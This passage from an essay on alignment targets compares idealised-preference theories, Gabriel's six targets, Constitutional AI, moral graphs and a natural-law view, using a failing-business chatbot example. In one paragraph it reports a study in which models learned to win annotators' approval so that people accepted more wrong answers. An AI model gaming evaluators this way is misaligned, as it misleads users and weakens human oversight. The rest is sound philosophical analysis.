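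- The system acts only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and people's wishes don't interfere with one another. If half of the extrapolated people wanted blunt chatbots and half wanted gentle ones, it would have no common wish to act on.
- Finally, the system extrapolates and interprets people's wishes in the way that they would wish it to.

The Alignment Forum's two main objections to coherent extrapolated volition are that human values may not converge and that such a system would be difficult to build. Yudkowsky described the task as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming. He considered his text on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI system with a description of a nice place to live.

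Answering the business question requires only the first two clauses, which are also the easiest to apply because someone can check the arithmetic. The later clauses would matter for a question such as how much flattery people should want from chatbots in general, where it is much harder to say what an extrapolated person would answer.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Rosati (1995) uses the term "Ideal Advisor" accounts for theories like Railton's and argues that they fail in two ways. Norlin (1995) sets out both arguments in a review of her paper.

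The first is that a person may not care what the adviser wants for her. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and feels nothing when they are hurt. An adviser who fully understood her situation would have to feel the friends' discomfort, which requires empathy that the woman lacks. The advice to be kinder may then leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate would be unmoved to hear that a chocolate-loving version of herself recommends chocolate pie.

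The second argument is that the adviser is incoherent. A person can compare two flavours of ice cream without becoming someone else, but fully appreciating a life of sympathy or a life of "resolute obtuseness" takes a certain kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have no settled personality from which to prefer one. David Sobel made the related point in 1994 that someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

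Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's first argument by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If the tactless woman would like to be a better friend, she has a reason of her own to listen to an adviser with more empathy, though Rosati's argument still holds if she has no such ideal.

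These replies seem good enough for most of what people ask chatbots. The business owner, for example, can learn his costs without changing what he cares about. The replies are less convincing when someone asks whether to have children, because becoming a parent may change what she cares about, and the limited facts she can take in beforehand may not include the ones that matter most.

Railton points out that giving people even a little information, or merely asking them to reflect, can change the preferences a researcher hopes to measure. He compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures, and says the theory needs an account of the disturbance. An annotator who has just spent an hour finding errors in cheerful answers may come to distrust cheerfulness and reject a warm answer that has nothing wrong with it.

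### Different procedures, different answers

Suppose the business owner reads interviews with 50 founders who went bankrupt, and then with 50 who got rich. His brother reads the same interviews in the opposite order. Both now have the same information, but the owner may have become cautious and his brother bold. If what the owner would want if fully informed depends on the order of reading, the question of what he would want has no single answer, and nothing in the theory gives a reason to prefer either order.

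Railton recognizes this problem and suggests that a large change in someone's beliefs can be built up from small ones whose effects we can predict fairly well. We know, for instance, that Lonnie would stop wanting his desire for milk to guide him if he learned what milk would do. Railton concedes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls a big "if". He also observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. That is some reason for optimism, though the desires may converge partly because people who spend time together pick up each other's tastes as well as beliefs.

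If several sets of wants remain equally appealing to A+, Railton counts them as equally good for A. This is sensible for two careers, but harder to accept when one procedure produces a generous person and the other a callous one, and each would consider the other a failure.

It is also hard to tell information from mere influence. After a year among traders, a man who once loved teaching may care only about money. He says he has learned what matters, while his earlier self would have said that the job had worn him down. They could disagree about this without either being wrong about any fact. The same problem arose with the music listener whose app changed her taste, and idealising her desires doesn't solve it until someone decides which experiences the procedure should include.

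People can still rely on conclusions that many reasonable procedures share. Almost any way of informing the owner would lead him to prefer hearing about his costs. But this agreement is only as reliable as the judgement about which procedures are reasonable.

### Whether the argument is circular

The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises the *Euthyphro* question about these theories. Is something in my interest because my idealised self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest?

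Despite his reputation as a desire theorist, Railton says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of certain facts about him, including his dehydration, his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones. Lonnie-Plus would recommend the liquids because of those facts, but his recommendation doesn't make them good. Railton compares him to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and estimates a one-in-five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. Her estimate doesn't make the chance one in five. On this account the adviser's recommendation is excellent evidence of what is good for Lonnie, which is close to the evidential reading of a preference. Desire is still relevant because some of the facts are about what Lonnie likes and could come to like.

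In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a theory that bases value on desire should appeal to what people would want if better informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's analogy with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, a flat battery would be no defect. Correcting people's desires likewise makes sense if the desires track something independent of them. Enoch argues that people who think desires create value have no good reason to correct them, beyond wanting their theory to give more believable answers.

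The same dilemma applies to a developer who prefers the labels of informed annotators. If she says those labels are better because people prefer informed labels, she is justifying one preference by appeal to another. If she says instead that informed people are more likely to see which answer is good, she has accepted a standard of goodness that the labels can fail to match.

Sobel responds that a desire resting on a mistake is, in one sense, a desire for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, rather than for the thing itself. Someone who thinks that desire makes things good therefore has her own reason to ask for accurate information, because only then does the person want the actual option. He compares this to cleansing the palate between samples of ice cream, which helps the taster sample each flavour accurately and requires no prior view about which is best. Enoch wasn't persuaded,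 and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right about facts. The annotators who thought the plan was sound were choosing praise for a sound plan, which wasn't one of the options. But the reply justifies only giving people an accurate picture of their options. It doesn't justify making them calmer, kinder or more like the people they wish they were, and several of the theories require more than accuracy.

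Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, published in the same symposium as Lewis's paper, adds principles of reason to the ideal conditions. Smith worries that if caring about justice is only how some people happen to be disposed, then disapproving of those who don't care makes no more sense than a citizen of Leningrad disapproving of a Berliner for loving Berlin. He therefore says that an act is right if a person would desire it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is to some extent desirable. If the ideal conditions include that principle, idealised people will unsurprisingly want to relieve pain. Smith is open about this, and grants that there may be no such principles. But the account then relies on the principle to settle what is right, since the desire only follows from it.

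Someone who wants to avoid such principles can appeal to standards that people already hold. The business owner already thinks that he should check his figures, sleep on large decisions and ask people who have run a shop. If he corrects his wish for praise by these standards, he uses some of his attitudes to correct others. This is circular in a sense, but not viciously so, just as it isn't vicious to test a doubtful memory against other memories. People can also question the standards themselves, though not all at once. Yudkowsky's last clause has this structure, since people's own wishes govern how the system extrapolates them.

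A drawback is that the result depends on the standards a person starts with. A member of a sect may sincerely believe that reading its critics corrupts the mind. The procedure he endorses leaves the critics out, so his corrected desires will suit the sect. Sobel can object that the member lacks an accurate picture of life outside the sect. That objection doesn't apply to someone who is accurately informed and cruel. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things that the rest of us find repulsive, and says that we should call such things morally bad instead of denying that they are good for the person. Saying that the cruel man is also mistaken about what is worth wanting requires a standard that doesn't come from his desires.

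### What developers can do for annotators

No training method can produce A+, but a developer can improve the conditions in which people choose. She can give annotators more time, a modest version of "thought faster", and help them know more by providing calculators, search engines and expert advice. Annotators can also discuss a pair before labelling it, or judge a debate in which two AI models argue for opposite answers.

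Better information could change a reward model's scores a lot. Suppose the developer shows her 100 annotators the accounts of the business, and the number who pick the frank answer rises from 12 to 70. The best-fitting scores then put the frank answer ahead by about 0.85, whereas the flattering answer had been ahead by 2. The training code is the same, but the score now predicts what people choose when they have seen the accounts.

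Experiments suggest that giving annotators criteria can change their labels a good deal. The annotators in *RubricBench* did much better with human-written criteria than with AI-generated ones. That comparison can't show how much the human-written criteria improved on unaided judgement, because the AI-generated ones may have made the annotators worse.

Help from an AI model can make people worse at judging answers. The participants in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the models had learned to win their approval, even on the programming task, where they could run their own tests. Debate might do better, since an opposing model could point out an invented statistic, but an annotator who can't check either model's claims may favor the more fluent one.

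Expertise doesn't guarantee convergence either. The experts who compared research reports often disagreed, more so in the arts than in law. Better information may therefore settle whether a contract is valid but leave people as divided as before over which description of a painting is better.

To measure the effect of reflection properly, researchers would have the same annotators label the same pairs before and after getting help. They would also need a second group to relabel the pairs without help, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that some labels change anyway, and researchers could mistake those changes for the result of careful thought. If a question has a correct answer, they could then count how many of the changes were improvements. Otherwise, they could ask annotators a month later whether they still agreed with their new choices, although the help may have influenced that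 answer too.

Railton asks what the user would want for himself if he knew everything. An annotator is a stranger with her own tastes, so even a perfectly informed one would not be Railton's adviser. An annotator who is an accountant and enjoys blunt criticism may choose a reply that a business owner would never finish reading. A developer could instead ask her what this owner would want to hear if he had seen the accounts. Her label would then be a prediction about another person's informed desires, and it could be wrong even if she knew what she wanted herself.

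## Proposals to align with something other than preference

A developer can ask annotators what the business owner would want once he had seen his accounts, but she is still training her chatbot on somebody's wants. Some writers on alignment think she should aim at something else, such as the owner's real interests, the standards of a good assistant, or facts about human nature. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. There is much less agreement about what should replace them. Any replacement also has to be turned into a training signal, and that step often reintroduces people's preferences.

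### Six possible targets

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. The last column below applies them to the owner of the failing business, who has asked whether his plan is sound.

| Target | The system does | A possible answer to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | "No", without a reason, since he asked only whether the plan was sound |
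| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | "No", with the reason and perhaps a way to fix the plan |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Praise, if he tends to return to chatbots that praise him |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The loss on each sale |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | The loss on each sale, even if no amount of information would make him want to hear it |
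| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | The loss on each sale, and the risk to the relatives who are lending him money |

Gabriel sees much to recommend aligning AI with people's interests, by which he means goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Informed preferences don't rule out harm, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt himself or others. A system that respected people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm anyone else. Gabriel also thinks people disagree less about these goods than about what it is rational to want, and that psychologists and economists can study what makes lives go well.

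He doesn't describe a training signal, but a developer could contact users after a year and reward the chatbot if they were healthier, less lonely or further from bankruptcy. This signal wouldn't depend on whether anyone had liked the answers, but it would be slow and noisy. The developer would also have to decide how much extra income makes up for how much loneliness. If the developer decided this by asking people, the signal would again include their preferences, this time as weights.

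Gabriel's main objection is that an action can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. For example, stealing may benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may benefit a society if it averts violence. An account of interests also leaves open how to trade one person's interests against another's and whether future people and animals count, and it may miss things that matter for their own sake, such as the natural environment.

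Gabriel therefore prefers values as the target, though he says that in practice developers can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. He thinks this could be worthwhile even if there are no objective values, because shared moral beliefs help people cooperate. This reason applies whether or not the beliefs are true, but Gabriel says developers may still need to constrain AI systems where a society widely supports an oppressive practice. Judging such a practice oppressive requires a standard from outside the society's own beliefs.

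### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which set out the four preferentist theses in order to reject them, starts from how people form preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because a ranking of two answers leaves out what is better about the higher one. People arrive at rankings by applying thick concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. To judge whether an answer was helpful, for instance, someone has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer got him closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages:

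1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each concept that bears on the choice.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against one another, where she can, to rank the options.
3. Decide: she acts on the ranking.

Suppose two annotators both score a frank answer 9 out of 10 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and a flattering answer 2 for honesty and 8 for kindness. One counts honesty double and prefers the frank answer, 22 to 12. The other counts kindness triple and prefers the flattering answer, 26 to 21. A developer who sees only which answer each annotator preferred can't tell that they gave the same scores and differ only in how they weigh honesty against kindness.

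Sometimes people can't weigh the options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them, just as people may be unable to rank Rodin and Mozart. If an annotator can't rank two answers but the form requires her to pick one, the dataset will contain a preference she doesn't have.

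The three stages describe how people decide rather than how to design an AI system, but they suggest a different training signal. Annotators would judge honesty and kindness separately, and the developer would train a reward model on each. The developer could then weight the two models to suit the context, since a eulogy and an audit call for different amounts of candour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to the system's social role to set these weights.

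Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think annotators usually judge an answer by a specific standard, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than by whether it is good overall. Calling a knife good in this narrower sense means that it cuts well. On their view, RLHF already trains systems to meet the standards of a role, although developers describe it as training on preferences. A developer who accepted this could keep collecting comparisons but treat each one as evidence of whether an answer met the standard. She could then discard a label that misapplied the standard, even if the annotator sincerely preferred that answer.

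A general-purpose chatbot's role is to be an assistant. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants or pretend to know which option is best when the options can't be compared. A good assistant may put a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and won't help one person harm another. Such an assistant would tell the shop owner that he will lose money on every sale. If the owner then wanted to keep the shop as an expensive hobby, the assistant would help him understand the cost and leave the choice to him.

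Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate these standards, rather than have developers settle them alone. Different systems would have different norms, much as drivers and doctors follow different rules. Counting preferences equally isn't always the right way to decide on these norms. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, but it may be fair to give the copyright holders a veto even though they are a small minority.

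If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms those people *would* agree to, or letting each group run its own system where this does little harm to outsiders. Separate systems would work well enough for poetry. Where a system can seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes.

Negotiation brings preferences back in, because what people agree to depends on what they want and on how badly off they would be without a deal. Suppose a company, its customers and a regulator all agreed that business chatbots should only encourage. The frank answer would then break the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could object that the owner's relatives had no say and could reasonably reject the agreement. That seems right, but the objection depends largely on who is being reasonable, and a further agreement can't settle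 that. Even a fair agreement would have only what Coyne calls authority, which doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are good.

### Principles written as text

Developers can also write the standards down, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*. A developer gives a language model a principle, a prompt and two answers, and asks it which answer fits the principle better. If the principle is to be honest about risks and the model picks the frank answer, the developer labels that answer "chosen" in the dataset, and training with the usual loss formula raises its score. Anthropic also had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trained it to produce the rewritten versions.

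People's preferences can still enter through the choice of principles and the model's training text. They enter more openly in Collective Constitutional AI, where members of the public submit statements and vote on one another's, and the statements with the broadest support become the constitution. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" among the results. The second would rule out both answers to the business question.

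Edelman and colleagues object that plain text doesn't settle how to apply a principle. Suppose a chatbot's constitution tells it to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain only the concepts, and the word "helpful" fits all three. If developers patch the text after something goes wrong, for example by adding "but be safe", the system may start refusing every medical question, which they couldn't predict from the wording.

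A constitution could instead require the "good" or "wise" answer and rely on the model's understanding of the word. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this could work. The idea resembles the earlier hope that a reward model might use what it learned about honesty in pretraining to improve on its labels. But they worry that nobody could find out what the model took "good" to mean, or ensure that its values were the best available rather than the average of those in its training text.

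These are real drawbacks, but not all of them are specific to constitutions. As Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, laws are vague too, and judges make them usable through precedent. A developer could similarly attach worked examples to each principle. A more structured account of values will usually still need a language model to apply it to a new conversation.

### Values as what people attend to

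Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues propose defining values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, which is merely instrumental. They may also look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation, and that criterion expresses a value.

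In one proposal, each value is recorded on a card that lists what a person pays attention to when she chooses by it. This separates values that share a name. One card for honesty lists doubts about the evidence and the line between fact and speculation. Another lists phrasings that the listener won't misread and openings for him to reply. A third is about whether the speaker's words feel true to herself. An annotator comparing two answers might get different results depending on which card she used.

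To test the method, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three prompts: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in replying. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to when making them. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card.

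The next step was to compare the cards. The paper defines one value as wiser than another for a person in some context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

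To find the leading values, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Each link runs from one value to another that participants judged wiser, and it counts for more if the value it comes from also ranks highly. Suppose participants judge A wiser than both B and C, and judge D wiser than A. Counting links would put A first, with two to D's one. With PageRank's usual settings, D gets 41% of the total score, A gets 34%, and B and C get about 12.5% each, because A passes much of its score on to D. A few judgements involving high-ranking values can therefore outweigh many others. This is useful if those judgements are wise, but a single mistaken link from a high-ranking value can badly distort the results.

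About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. The researchers also tracked a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a participant who had considered an abortion herself. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the method can identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance.

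The approval figures are decent evidence that people would accept such a process, but weaker evidence that it finds wiser values, since Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated flattering answers highly. One value's rise is suggestive at most, and having faced a decision doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. Participants endorsed values from other prompts as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers read this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were agreeable enough to seem wise in any situation.

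The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to GPT-4's storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. A good check would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions for every pair of values and see whether participants still favoured the same value.

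Edelman and colleagues leave the training itself to future work but suggest how it could go. For each context, human or AI annotators would use the winning cards to choose among possible answers, and the reward model would learn from these comparisons, as before. What people want influences these comparisons less than it influences ordinary ones, because participants vote on what is wiser and annotators judge by the card. But if most participants share a mistake about what is wise, the graph will contain it.

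Edelman and colleagues treat the moral graph as one example of a broader approach, which they call thick models of value. These would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without specifying what anyone should value. They could require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, to have arisen from real moral situations, or to correct an error in an earlier value. The last requirement would help distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from a change of taste.

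Such restrictions probably cannot stay neutral. Edelman and colleagues would exclude "acquiring wealth" as merely instrumental, but Spinoza's miser wants money for its own sake. Either the restrictions allow his value, or someone has decided that he is wrong about living well. Edelman and colleagues might reasonably accept the second option, but it would commit them to a view about what is good. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

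### Human nature as the standard

The 2026 essay *Alignment to What?* is written in the tradition of Aquinas, who held that things are desirable because they are good. It argues that all these proposals share a flaw. Even if a developer chose a rule so well that nobody disputed it, the rule's authority would still come from people having chosen it. If someone powerful later replaced it with a worse rule, defenders of the original could appeal only to other people's choices. The essay concludes that AI systems will be open to capture until their standard comes from something other than what people prefer or decree.

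Its alternative is to find the standard in what things are. A triangle ought to have three straight sides because of what a triangle is, and a heart that fails to circulate blood is defective whatever anyone prefers. Human beings likewise flourish by living in accordance with their nature, and biology, psychology and medicine can investigate what that involves. (The essay also repeats the circularity objection to idealised preferences.)

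According to the essay, Gabriel comes close to this view and then retreats. It argues that stealing and scapegoating show a conflict between interests only if well-being means some people gaining at the expense of others. On its account, a thief acts against well-being by stealing, and using an innocent person as a mere means is contrary to the good of persons, so nobody should weigh it against the violence it would prevent. This is close to what Socrates said about Archelaus, and it needs the same defence. Medicine can establish that punishment harms the scapegoat, but not that his good may never be outweighed. The essay leaves that argument for later in the series, and Gabriel's objection stands until then.

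A different objection, from a reader, is that organs and activities seldom have a single function. Bones support the body, produce blood cells and store calcium. Eating provides nutrition and strengthens social bonds. The essay's author replied that several functions are still functions, so nature still contains standards that nobody chose. The reply is fair, but a reward model has to rank answers, and the rankings matter most when functions conflict. If a man on a strict diet asks whether to eat the cake at his daughter's wedding, facts about nutrition and social bonds will bear on the answer, but it is much less clear that his nature determines how to weigh them.

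The essay proposes no training signal. In the discussion below it, the author rejects giving a system a ranked list of human goods and says it should instead be oriented towards the truth about what is good for people. A developer would still need examples of that truth, perhaps from research on health and relationships or from answers labelled by doctors and psychologists. Some of that research measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are, so this approach could also end up relying on preferences and face the problem of Sen's uncomplaining widows.

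### Who sets the standard

Under all of these proposals, people write the standard, interpret it and decide whether to adopt it. They also disagree about it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on the ethics of AI, which found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial differences over what the principles meant and how to apply them. An annotator who knows only that answers should be "fair" therefore has little guidance on which answer to pick. Private companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa and South and Central America were poorly represented.

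Gabriel thinks this disagreement would persist even if someone discovered the true moral theory, because evidence and argument wouldn't persuade all reasonable people. Building the theory into powerful AI systems would then impose it on people who weren't persuaded, which could become a form of domination. He would rather look for fair ways to choose principles, such as building on the human rights that many traditions already accept, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and holding votes after public discussion.

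*Alignment to What?* draws the opposite lesson about power, arguing that a standard is easier to capture when it rests on people's choices. History gives some support to both sides. From the 1930s the Soviet government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and persecuted biologists who disagreed with him. Because the facts of heredity didn't depend on anyone's choice, Lysenko was wrong and others could eventually show it, but this did little to protect the biologists. A developer who claims to know what is good for people needs outside checks at least as much as one who claims only to know what they like.

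The best reply to the objection that a system can learn a standard only through people is that we also learn physics through people. In the discussion of *Alignment to What?*, one reader doubted that any knowledge is objective. The author answered that people can be wrong about physics, and likewise about flourishing, because "there is something we are wrong about." Fallible people write physics textbooks, but their errors don't change how the world works. In the same way, the 88 annotators who chose the flattering answer can be mistaken, so a developer has a reason to keep checking their labels even when nearly all of them agree.

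The reply is sound, but it doesn't require a good independent of desire, since a desire theorist can also call the 88 mistaken. And in Wentworth's imagined world of people who enjoy torturing animals, anyone who appealed to such a good would have to explain how they knew about it, since no human annotator there would agree with them.
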